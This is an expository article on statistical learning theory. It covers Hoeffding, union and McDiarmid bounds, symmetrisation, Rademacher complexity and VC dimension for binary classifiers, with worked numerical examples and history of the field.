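# Rademacher and VC-Dimension Bounds on the Error of Binary Classifiers

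## Training error, true error and the bound for finitely many classifiers

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a guaranteed limit on the difference between a classifier's error rate on the examples it was learned from and its error rate on new cases. The first rate is easy to measure, but the second is unknown and usually higher, because the learning procedure picked the classifier for its success on the examples. The bounds treated here apply to binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups, such as spam and legitimate mail. They depend on the number of examples and on how rich a set of classifiers the procedure could choose from, and they hold for any process that generates the data.

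The best-known bound of this kind is of order sqrt(d log n / n), where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, a whole number that measures the richness of the set of classifiers. Its proof extends a simpler argument for finite sets of classifiers, which uses only two facts from elementary probability.

### The learning problem

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, −1 or +1. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with papayas: x records a fruit's colour and softness, and y records whether it tasted good. The theory assumes that the learner's n examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution, which the learner does not know, and that future cases come from the same distribution. It assumes nothing else about the distribution, so the label need not be a function of the input,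 and two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different.

Before the data arrive, the learner settles on a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers from which it will choose. Two numbers then describe each classifier h in H:

- the true error L(h), the probability that h mislabels a new example;
- the training error L̂(h), the fraction of the n training examples that h mislabels.

The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h). The learner can compute only L̂(h), so the natural strategy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a classifier in H with the lowest training error. The learner's success is measured by the excess error, which is the true error of the chosen classifier minus L*, the lowest true error that any classifier in H attains.

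We use one example throughout. The inputs have 10 numerical features, and H is the set of all linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. There are n = 10,000 training examples, and the bound fails with probability at most δ = 0.05.

### One classifier, written down before the data arrive

Suppose somebody writes down a single classifier h without looking at the data. On each example h errs with probability L(h), independently of the other examples, so the training error behaves like the fraction of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With 10,000 tosses that fraction has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, turns this into a guarantee for every n:

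P( L(h) − L̂(h) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

To prove the bound, let Z_i equal L(h) − 1 if h errs on example i, and L(h) if it does not. Each Z_i has mean zero, and its two possible values differ by 1. The gap is the average of the Z_i, so for any s > 0 it exceeds ε exactly when exp(s ΣZ_i) exceeds exp(snε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable exceeds a level t > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by t. The gap therefore exceeds ε with probability at most the mean of exp(s ΣZ_i) divided by exp(snε). Because the Z_i are independent, the mean of exp(s ΣZ_i) is the product of the means of the n factors exp(sZ_i), each of which is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is then at most exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

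Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in its usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + sqrt( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example the last term is 0.012. A two-sided version, which also limits how far the training error can exceed the true error, replaces log(1/δ) with log(2/δ) and gives 0.014. Neither value depends on the number of features or the size of H. A test set works because the classifier is fixed once training is over, so 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate its true error to within 0.014, however complicated the classifier is.

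### A classifier chosen by looking at the data

The same inequality does not apply directly to the classifier that ERM returns, because it holds for each h fixed in advance and ERM uses the training sample to choose its classifier. Gammerman and Vovk (2015) report in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* that it was common in 1960s Moscow, where Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis were working out the theory, to apply the inequality anyway on the grounds that the chosen classifier is in H. Some very distinguished colleagues reasoned this way. In the summer of 1965, Chervonenkis argued the point with the professor Yakov Khurgin. Chervonenkis said that a random person in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but that the odds change in a venereal clinic, which is also in Moscow, and he compared looking for the best decision rule to a trip to the clinic.

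Each classifier has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is much lower than its true error. Each of these sets has small probability, but they differ from one classifier to the next, and ERM tends to pick classifiers for which the sample drawn is unlucky. The proof fails at the independence step because the choice of classifier depends on all n examples, so the chosen classifier's mistakes on them are no longer independent (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*).

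A learner can have zero training error and still have a high true error. In an example from Franc's *Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021), inputs are spread uniformly over an interval, and the label is +1 with probability 0.8 whatever the input. The learner memorises the training examples, repeats the stored label for any input it has seen, and answers −1 to everything else. For every sample size n, its training error is 0 and its true error is 0.8, whereas always answering +1 would give a true error of 0.2.

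Suppose H consists of a million classifiers that all guess at random, so that each has true error 0.5. On 10,000 examples, their training errors scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the lowest is about 0.476. Selection alone produces a gap of about 0.024 between the best classifier's training error and its true error, twice the bound of 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier.

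### The union bound

The repair is to demand that the bound hold for all classifiers in H at once, so that it no longer matters which one the learner picks or how. The tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each classifier a failure probability of δ/|H|, where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each one separately, and the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

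L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + sqrt( (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Lampert's *Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) states the result in this form. The two-sided version again has log(2/δ), and for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it gives the following.

| Number of classifiers | Two-sided bound on the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.040 |

With δ = 0.05, going from one classifier to a million only about doubles the bound. The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially in nε², so a small increase in ε offsets a large increase in the number of classifiers. Solving for n gives n ≥ log(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²), so halving ε quadruples the number of examples required. For a million classifiers, guaranteeing that every training error is within 0.01 of the true error takes about 87,500 examples.

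The union bound is loose when the classifiers resemble each other, but close to exact when they are unrelated. In one sample out of twenty, the best of the million random guessers has a training error at least 0.027 below its true error. The one-sided bound gives 0.029 for the same probability.

The same calculation applies to reusing a test set. If a team trains 20 classifiers before looking at the test set and keeps the one with the lowest test error, the guarantee weakens from 0.014 to 0.018. If the team then trains new classifiers based on the test results, the count must include every classifier it might have tested, and the guarantee can weaken quickly.

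### From uniform convergence to a guarantee for ERM

A uniform convergence guarantee states that |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once. According to Gammerman and Vovk, the term entered the subject during the 1965 argument, when Khurgin objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding uniform convergence and Chervonenkis agreed that they were. In the introduction to *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis contrast the classical law of large numbers, which concerns the frequency of one event, with the need to judge a whole class of events from the same sample.

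Uniform convergence to within ε implies that ERM has an excess error of at most 2ε. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM returns, and let h* be a classifier in H with the lowest true error, L*. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε = L* + 2ε.

The first and last inequalities follow from uniform convergence, applied to ĥ and h* respectively. The middle one holds because no classifier in H has a lower training error than ĥ.

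With a million classifiers, this bound puts the true error of ERM within 0.059 of that of the best classifier in H. The bound is slightly loose because h*, unlike ĥ, does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without a union bound. Splitting δ evenly between the two steps gives terms of about 0.030 and 0.014, whose unrounded sum is about 0.043.

The guarantee is relative to L*, so if every classifier in H has high error, ERM will reliably find one that is nearly as good as the best of them but still has high error. A larger H can lower L* but increases log|H|, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat this trade-off as the central decision in choosing a class. The memorising learner is at one extreme of this trade-off, because its class contains a perfect fit to every sample and its training error is therefore uninformative.

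### Why counting fails for linear classifiers

This bound is uninformative for the running example. A linear classifier on 10 features has 11 real-valued parameters, the ten weights and the threshold. There are therefore infinitely many such classifiers, so log|H| and the bound are both infinite.

One way to get a finite H is to count only the classifiers a computer can represent, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the "discretization trick". If the machine stores each number in 64 bits, H contains at most 2^704 classifiers. The logarithm of that number is 488, and the two-sided bound is 0.157, which is reasonable as a rough estimate. But with 32-bit numbers the bound drops to 0.111, although the classifiers are for all practical purposes the same. A quantity that depends on the number format can't be measuring the difficulty of the learning problem. For larger models the estimate stops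 being useful. For a 100-megabyte neural network, small by current standards, Sutherland calculates that the bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee an excess error below 0.2 with probability one half.

The union bound is loose when H contains near-duplicate classifiers. Tilting the boundary of a linear classifier by a tiny angle will almost certainly leave its labels on all 10,000 training points unchanged. The original and tilted classifiers then have identical training errors and nearly equal true errors, so a sample that is misleading for one is misleading for the other. The union bound still adds their failure probabilities as if the two failures never happened together, and it adds another for every further tilt. The bound should instead depend on the number of distinct ways H can label a sample, which is finite even when H is infinite. Using that number takes an extra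 argument, because the labellings depend on the sample and the union bound applies only to a list fixed beforehand.

A single error bound can cover an infinite class, as a much older example shows. Given n independent draws from an unknown distribution, we can estimate the probability of a value of at most t by the fraction of the draws that are at most t. There is one such event for each real t, so there are infinitely many. *Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems* (Gaenssler and Wellner, *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences*, 2006) quotes a 1956 inequality stating that the largest error over all t exceeds λ with probability at most C exp(−2nλ²), where C is a constant. Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that C can be 2. With 10,000 draws, all the estimates are therefore accurate to within 0.014 at once with probability at least 95%, the same figure as for a single event.

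Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved in 1933 that this largest error tends to zero, Glivenko for continuous distributions and Cantelli for all distributions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the general condition on a class of events in 1966, announced it in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. According to Gammerman and Vovk, the probabilist Boris Gnedenko had told them that their work was not statistics, and the note appeared under "Cybernetics". In its introduction they gave the construction of learning algorithms as a motive, and Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, dates the true beginnings of statistical learning theory to the note. Computer scientists took up the theory in the 1980s. Leslie Valiant proposed a formal definition of learnability in 1984, and two years later Anselm Blumer and colleagues linked it to the quantity they named the Vapnik–Chervonenkis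 dimension. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, came into learning theory around 2000. Koltchinskii and Panchenko note in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, written at about that time, that probabilists had long used such random signs in proofs. Koltchinskii's new idea was to compute the quantity from the data and use it as a measure of accuracy. Uniform convergence is still an active subject, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, determined, up to a constant factor, how many examples it requires for classes of real-valued functions.

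## From the generalisation gap to the fitting of random labels

An infinite class has too many classifiers for the union bound, so the standard proof follows a single number instead, the largest gap in the class:

Φ(S) = sup over h in H of ( L(h) − L̂(h) ).

S is the training sample, and sup (the supremum) is the maximum, or the value the gaps approach if there is no maximum. The first half of the proof shows that Φ(S) is nearly always close to its mean, then bounds the mean by a measure of how well H can fit random labels.

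### The largest gap stays close to its mean

Hoeffding's inequality concerns averages of independent terms, and Φ(S) is not an average. An inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989 covers any function f of independent variables that depends only a little on each of them. If replacing the i-th variable alone can change f by at most c_i, then for every t > 0

P( f − E f ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ c_i² ),

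where E f is the mean of f.

For Φ(S), every c_i equals 1/n. Replacing one example leaves L(h) alone and changes the number of training mistakes by at most one, so each gap moves by at most 1/n, and the largest gap can't move further than that. The sum of the c_i² is then 1/n and the right-hand side is exp(−2nt²), exactly as in Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + sqrt( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

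In the running example the last term is 0.012, the same as for a single classifier, although H is now infinite.

The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality, except that it reveals the examples one at a time. Let M_i be the mean of f given the first i examples. Then M_0 is the overall mean and M_n is f itself, so f − E f is the sum of the n steps M_i − M_{i−1}. Given the earlier examples, each step has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most c_i, so it contributes a factor of at most exp(s²c_i²/8) to the mean of exp(s(f − E f)). That mean is therefore at most exp(s² Σ c_i² / 8), which is the lemma on which Zhang and Amini (2022) base the inequality in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*. Applying Markov's inequality and choosing the best s completes the proof.

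This step uses only one fact about H, that each loss is 0 or 1, so it can be loose. For the million random guessers, Φ(S) has a mean of about 0.024, and in 19 samples out of 20 it exceeds that mean by less than 0.003, whereas McDiarmid's inequality allows 0.012. But in the running example this step can loosen the bound by at most 0.012, however rich the class, so any serious problem with the bound must come from E Φ(S).

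### A second sample and random swaps

The mean E Φ(S) is hard to bound directly because it contains L(h) for every h in H, and L(h) depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrisation removes L(h) by introducing a hypothetical second sample.

A ghost sample is a set of n further examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the n training examples. The loss ℓ_i(h) is 1 if h mislabels training example i and 0 otherwise, and ℓ'_i(h) is the same loss on ghost example i. The true error L(h) is the expected error of h on the ghost sample, so the gap L(h) − L̂(h) is the expected value, over ghost samples, of (1/n) Σ (ℓ'_i(h) − ℓ_i(h)).

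The largest of several means is at most the mean of the largest value, because in the second case we can pick a different h for each ghost sample. Therefore

E Φ(S) ≤ E sup over h of (1/n) Σ ( ℓ'_i(h) − ℓ_i(h) ).

The true error has gone, and what is left compares two finite samples. Now toss a fair coin for each i, and on tails exchange training example i with ghost example i. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the pair of samples after the swaps has the same distribution as before, and the mean on the right-hand side is unchanged. The only effect of a swap is to reverse the sign of the i-th difference. If σ_i is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the right-hand side therefore equals

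E sup over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i ( ℓ'_i(h) − ℓ_i(h) ).

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the ghost part and the training part separately. They have the same mean, because the two samples have the same distribution and −σ_i is as much a fair coin toss as σ_i. This gives

E Φ(S) ≤ 2 E sup over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_i(h).

The expected value on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, which contains, for each h, the function that maps an example (x, y) to 1 if h(x) ≠ y and to 0 otherwise. For any class F of functions, the Rademacher complexity R_n(F) is the expected value, over both the sample z_1, …, z_n and the signs σ_i, of the supremum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(z_i). The signs are named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. Averaging over the signs alone, with the sample held fixed, gives the empirical Rademacher complexity R̂_n(F).

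Once we fix the sample, the only randomness left is in the coin tosses, so we can work with their known distribution instead of the unknown one. This also lets us use a union bound over the labellings that H can produce. Those labellings depend on the sample, but we fix the sample before tossing the coins.

### From the loss class to random labels

For 0–1 loss we can go further and remove the labels y. Both h(x) and y are −1 or +1, so their product is 1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, and

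1[h(x) ≠ y] = ( 1 − y h(x) ) / 2.

Put this into the definition of the complexity of the loss class. The sum splits into (1/2n) Σ σ_i, which is the same for every h and has mean zero, and −(1/2n) Σ σ_i y_i h(x_i). Whatever the labels are, −σ_i y_i is again a fair random sign, so we may rename it σ_i. The complexity of the loss class is therefore exactly half that of H, and the 2 from symmetrisation cancels the half. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

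L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R_n(H) + sqrt( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the bound in this form. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) carries out the general argument, including McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation, in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

Their work also makes explicit a condition that textbooks tend to leave unstated, which is that Φ(S) must be measurable. When H is uncountable, this may fail, and then the mean of Φ(S) is undefined. Linear classifiers meet the condition, because those with rational weights and thresholds form a countable class with the same supremum. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, considers the version of the argument that uses the probability of a large difference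 between the two samples. He shows that this probability always exists if the true labelling is measurable and real parameters index the classifiers through a measurable formula, as they do for neural networks.

The Rademacher complexity of H has a concrete meaning. Treat σ_i as a label for x_i, chosen by coin toss. Then (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) is the fraction of these random labels that h gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong, or 1 minus twice its error rate on them. Taking the supremum over h means choosing the classifier with the lowest error, so

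R_n(H) = 1 − 2 × (mean lowest error rate of H on random labels).

If the best linear classifier typically mislabels 4,800 of 10,000 randomly labelled points, the complexity is 0.04. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so any improvement over chance measures how much the training error can fall just from choosing the classifier that best fits the labels.

A single function has complexity 0, because a classifier fixed before the coin tosses is right half the time on average. The bound then reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. A class that can produce every labelling of n distinct points has complexity 1, because one of its classifiers always matches the coin tosses exactly, and the bound on the true error then exceeds 100%. The complexity of every class of binary classifiers lies between these two values. A class of two classifiers, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1,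 has complexity of about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 for 10,000 points, because the better of the two gains from any imbalance between heads and tails.

### What symmetrisation costs

For the million random guessers, whose mean largest gap is 0.024, we can calculate how much each step of the proof loosens the bound. Replacing the true error with the error on a ghost sample adds a second, equal source of noise, which multiplies the mean by √2 to give 0.034. Bounding the two samples separately multiplies it by √2 again, to 0.049. McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.012, so the final bound is 0.061, about twice the 0.029 that the union bound gives for the same class. Symmetrisation is therefore a poor tool for a finite class of unrelated classifiers. It is more useful when many classifiers are near-duplicates, because they make nearly the same mistakes on the random labels and so add almost nothing to the complexity.

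In general the bound is loose by at most a constant factor. The lecture notes *Lecture 25* state the reverse inequality for the two-sided gap, the largest value of |L̂(h) − L(h)| in the class. They first centre the loss class by subtracting from each loss its mean L(h). The mean two-sided gap is then at least half the Rademacher complexity of the centred class, where the complexity is defined with the absolute value of the sum inside the supremum.

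The proof uses the same steps in reverse. We start with the signed sum of ℓ_i(h) − L(h), write L(h) as the expected loss on a ghost sample, and move the supremum inside that expectation, which cannot decrease the result. Swapping the paired losses wherever the sign is negative removes the signs and leaves the difference between the errors of h on the two samples. Each error differs from L(h) by at most the two-sided gap of its own sample, so the expected supremum of the difference is at most twice the mean gap.

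Centring changes the complexity of the loss class by at most 1/(2√n). The mean two-sided gap is therefore at least R_n(H)/4 − 1/(4√n). If the complexity of the linear classifiers were 0.04, their mean two-sided gap would be at least 0.0075. So if a bound built on Rademacher complexity exceeds the true two-sided gap by a large factor, the excess must come from replacing R_n(H) with something easier to compute.

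The reverse inequality does not hold for Φ(S) itself, which measures only how far training error falls below true error. A counterexample is the class behind Franc's memorising learner, whose members output +1 on some finite set of inputs and −1 everywhere else. Suppose the inputs are uniform on an interval and every label is −1. Each classifier has true error 0, because a finite set has probability zero, so its training error is never below its true error and Φ(S) is 0. Yet the class can produce every labelling of n distinct points, so R_n(H) is 1. If every label were +1 instead, each classifier would have true error 1, some would have training error 0, and Φ(S) would be 1. The complexity is the same in both cases because the labels cancel, so the bound has to cover the worse case.

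The cancellation also means that the bound does not improve when H contains a classifier that fits the real labels well. Local Rademacher complexity, which takes the supremum only over classifiers with small error, gives some improvement in this case. Even a tight bound on the two-sided gap is loose for the classifier that the learner returns if that classifier's gap is far below the largest in H.

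### Measuring the complexity with coin tosses

R_n(H) is a mean over samples, so it still depends on how the inputs are distributed. The empirical complexity R̂_n(H) depends only on the inputs in hand. Replacing one example changes the empirical complexity of the loss class by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it as well. Allow a failure probability of δ/2 for Φ(S) and δ/2 for the complexity. The first use of the inequality costs sqrt(log(2/δ)/(2n)), and the second costs the same amount twice, because the complexity of the loss class enters the bound with a factor of 2. Every h in H then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

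L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R̂_n(H) + 3 sqrt( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example, the last term is 0.041 instead of 0.012. Applying the inequality only once, to the difference between Φ(S) and R̂_n(H), gives a slightly better bound. Changing one example changes that difference by at most 3/n, so log(1/δ) replaces log(2/δ) and the term falls to 0.037.

The empirical complexity is still an average over 2^n patterns of signs. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* that one random pattern is enough for a good estimate. In the 1/n convention used here, and with an absolute value around the sum, the supremum for a single sample and a single draw of signs differs from R_n(H) by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). For 10,000 examples, one draw lands within about 0.027 of the true complexity with probability at least 95%. The theorem gives the same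 guarantee for the average over all patterns, so it shows no benefit from extra draws. Both guarantees again follow from McDiarmid's inequality, since no single example or sign has much influence on the supremum.

Running ERM after replacing the real labels with coin tosses gives an estimate of the Rademacher complexity. If the lowest error rate on these random labels is e, the estimate is 1 − 2e. This requires no new data and no knowledge of the distribution, but it does require the exact minimum, which can be hard to compute. Minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard for some classes, including linear classifiers when the number of features can grow, so no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem unless P = NP. If some linear classifier makes no mistakes, linear programming finds one quickly. But random labels on 10,000 points with 10 features practically never allow a perfect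 fit, so the learner must find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, and the linear programming method no longer applies.

An approximate method doesn't solve the problem. If the search misses the best classifier, the error rate it finds on the random labels is too high, so the estimated complexity is too low and the resulting bound may be false. A search that fits the random labels perfectly is conclusive, since no classifier can do better, which is why experiments in which neural networks fit random labels are convincing.

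Bartlett and Mendelson also discuss the maximum discrepancy, a variant of Rademacher complexity that uses no random signs. It is the largest difference, over the functions in a class, between a function's average on the first half of the sample and its average on the second half. They show that its mean agrees with the Rademacher complexity up to a factor of 2 and a term of order 1/√n. For 0–1 loss, one computes it by flipping the real labels on one half of the sample and running ERM on the result, which is in general no easier than running ERM on random labels.

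### Conventions and other losses

Formulas from different sources cannot safely be combined, because authors define Rademacher complexity differently. Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and multiply it by 2/n, whereas Mohri uses 1/n and no absolute value. The lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity* by Rastogi use 2/n without the absolute value. For a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, the four conventions give the following bounds.

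| Source | Factor | Absolute value | Bound on the mean largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohri | 1/n | no | 2R_n |
| Rastogi | 2/n | no | R_n |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | R_n |
| Sonoda and colleagues | 1/n | yes | 2R_n |

For 0–1 loss, Bartlett and Mendelson's bound on the gap contains the term R_n(H)/2. Inserting a complexity computed with 1/n instead of 2/n makes this term half as large as the proof supports. The absolute value in the definition makes no difference if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, as the class of linear classifiers does. It does matter for the smallest classes. The absolute value raises the complexity of a single function, computed with 1/n, from 0 to about 0.8/√n, because it counts a chance excess of wrong answers as well as right ones.

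Many learners do not minimise the 0–1 loss. They produce a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label, and minimise a smoother function of y f(x). The contraction inequality transfers the argument to such losses. Suppose that φ is K-Lipschitz, meaning that |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ K|a − b| for all a and b. Then

R̂_n(φ ∘ F) ≤ K R̂_n(F),

where φ ∘ F is the class of functions φ(f(x)) for f in F. A different φ for each example is also allowed, so the labels can enter.

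The proof starts by fixing every sign except σ_1. Averaging over σ_1 means choosing one function f for σ_1 = 1 and another, g, for σ_1 = −1, so the first example contributes φ(f(x_1)) − φ(g(x_1)), which is at most K|f(x_1) − g(x_1)|. Since f and g have interchangeable roles, we can let f be the one with the larger value at x_1 and drop the absolute value. This gives the expression we would have had with Kf(x_1) in place of φ(f(x_1)), and repeating the argument for each example proves the inequality. The version that Bartlett and Mendelson take from Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand is for complexities defined with the absolute value, requires φ(0) = 0, and has 2K in place of K.

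The factor of one half for 0–1 loss is a special case. The loss is 1 when y h(x) is −1 and 0 when y h(x) is 1, so it changes by 1 over a distance of 2, and K is 1/2.

Rastogi's slides apply contraction to a margin loss, which is 1 when y f(x) ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at y f(x) = γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its slope is at most 1/γ in absolute value, and it is never less than the 0–1 loss. The true error is therefore at most the average margin loss on the training sample plus (2/γ) R_n(F) plus sqrt(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

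For linear scores w · x, where w has length at most W and every x has length at most X, Sonoda and colleagues verified in Lean the standard result that the empirical complexity is at most WX/√n. With W = X = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the complexity term is 0.2. Unlike a guarantee based on the VC dimension of linear classifiers, this one does not depend on the number of features. However, an example classified correctly by a margin of less than γ still incurs part of the loss.

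### Dependent examples

The proof uses the independence of the examples twice. McDiarmid's inequality requires independence, although the examples may have different distributions. Symmetrisation requires that swapping a training example with its counterpart in the ghost sample leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged. If training examples 1 and 2 are always identical, swapping only the first can produce a training sample in which they differ, so the argument fails.

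Treating dependent examples as independent can make the deviation term much too small. If a data set of 10,000 examples consists of 1,000 independent ones, each repeated ten times, the term should be 0.039, not 0.012. Most corrections for dependent data replace n with a smaller effective sample size.

For sequential data, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, assume that the distribution stays the same over time and that the influence of the past fades. They cut the sequence into 2*μ* blocks of *a* consecutive examples and use every other block. If *a* is large enough, these blocks are nearly independent, and the usual proof applies with blocks in place of examples. The bound then contains *μ* instead of *n*, and the remaining dependence between blocks reduces the available *δ*. Suppose that in the running example the dependence vanishes after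 50 steps. Then *a* is 50, *μ* is 100, and the deviation term is 0.136, more than ten times its value for independent data. Part of that increase comes from the method, which treats each block as a single example.

Zhang and Amini represent dependence with a graph that joins examples that may depend on each other. They divide the examples into groups with no joined pairs, so that the examples within each group are independent. For functions that can be split along these groups, the exponent in McDiarmid's inequality is divided by the graph's fractional chromatic number, which is at most one more than the largest number of neighbours of any example. If each of the 10,000 examples depends on at most four others, the effective sample size is at least 2,000 and the deviation term is at most 0.027.

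Weak dependence spread over the whole data set can loosen the bounds less. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2019) considers data from networks, such as friends who influence one another. Dobrushin's condition measures the influence of one example on another by how much changing the first can shift the distribution of the second, and it requires the influences on any one example to add up to less than 1. Data that exceed this limit only slightly can be extremely dependent. Under a somewhat stronger condition of the same type, the paper shows that the mean largest gap is at most a constant times its bound for independent data, even though every example may depend on every other. Both this result and that of Mohri and Rostamizadeh assume that each training example has the same distribution as the new cases, so neither covers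 a classifier trained on one population and used on another.

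## VC dimension and the number of distinct labellings

Rademacher complexity is hard to compute, but for n fixed inputs it depends on H only through the labels that its classifiers give those inputs. Two classifiers that agree on all n inputs have the same value of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) for every choice of signs σ_i, so we need only one of them to compute the supremum. Wang points out in *Vapnik-Chervonekis (VC) Theory* that an infinite class therefore has the same empirical complexity as a finite one that produces the same labellings of the sample. The n inputs have only 2^n possible labellings, so the supremum is a maximum over a finite list, and the task is to bound the length of that list.

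The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of distinct labellings that H can produce on n inputs. We take the maximum over all choices of inputs, so Γ(n) does not depend on the distribution of the data. H shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters sets of every size. A class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets, so Γ(n) = 2^n for every n up to d, and Γ(n) < 2^n for every n greater than d.

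Proving that a class H has VC dimension d takes two arguments. For the lower bound, it is enough to find one set of d points that H shatters, even if H fails to shatter most other sets of that size. For the upper bound, one must show that every set of d + 1 points has a labelling that no classifier in H produces.

### Thresholds, intervals and polygons

A threshold classifier on a line labels x as +1 if x ≤ t and −1 otherwise. Given n points, it labels the leftmost k as +1 and the rest as −1, where k can be any number from 0 to n, so Γ(n) = n + 1. A single point can receive either label, but of two points, the left one can't be −1 while the right one is +1, so d = 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the same count for the events "the value is at most t" to recover Glivenko's theorem as a special case of their own.

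An interval classifier answers +1 between two endpoints and −1 elsewhere. Given n distinct points on the real line, the positive points form one consecutive block, which we can choose in n(n+1)/2 ways, or there are none. The number of distinct labellings is therefore Γ(n) = n(n+1)/2 + 1. Intervals shatter any two points, but they can't label three points +1, −1, +1 in order, so the VC dimension is d = 2.

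In the plane, rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4. Four points at the ends of a cross can be labelled in all 16 ways, because each side of the rectangle can move independently to include or exclude one of them. Given any five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest one contains all five, so it can't label those points +1 and a remaining point −1. Topics in Learning Theory's *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (2026) gives both arguments.

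The VC dimension of convex polygons is infinite. If n points lie on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the positive points contains those points and none of the others (for one or two positive points, a thin triangle works). Limiting the polygons to p sides reduces the dimension to 2p + 1, according to Mohri.

### Linear classifiers

The class of linear classifiers on k features has VC dimension k + 1. Each classifier outputs the sign of f(x) = w · x + b, or +1 when f(x) = 0.

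For the lower bound, take the origin and the k points e_1, …, e_k, where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Given any labels y_0, y_1, …, y_k, let b = y_0/2 and w_i = y_i. At the origin f equals y_0/2, which has the sign of y_0. At e_i it equals y_i + y_0/2, which has the sign of y_i because y_0/2 is too small to change it. So the class shatters these k + 1 points.

For the upper bound, take any k + 2 points x_1, …, x_{k+2} and put an extra coordinate equal to 1 in front of each. These k + 2 vectors lie in k + 1 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent, and some coefficients c_i, not all zero, satisfy Σ c_i = 0 and Σ c_i x_i = 0. Hence Σ c_i f(x_i) = 0 for every linear f. Now give x_i the label −1 if c_i < 0 and +1 otherwise. At least one c_i is negative, because the coefficients sum to zero and are not all zero. If some f produced these labels, the terms with c_i ≥ 0 would be at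 least 0 and the terms with c_i < 0 would be strictly positive, so the sum would be positive, contradicting Σ c_i f(x_i) = 0.

Lines in the plane cannot produce every labelling of four points. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Lines can produce every labelling of three points that are not on one line.

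The upper bound relies only on the functions f forming a vector space of dimension k + 1. Wang states the general result that if the functions f form a vector space of dimension m, the classifiers sign f(x) have VC dimension at most m. Quadratic functions of 10 features have 66 coefficients (one constant, 10 linear and 55 of second order), so classifiers with quadratic boundaries have VC dimension at most 66, compared with at most 11 for linear classifiers.

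### VC dimension is not a count of parameters

In most of these examples d equals the number of parameters, but d can easily be smaller. A threshold classifier whose threshold is the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers has a thousand parameters, and d is still 1.

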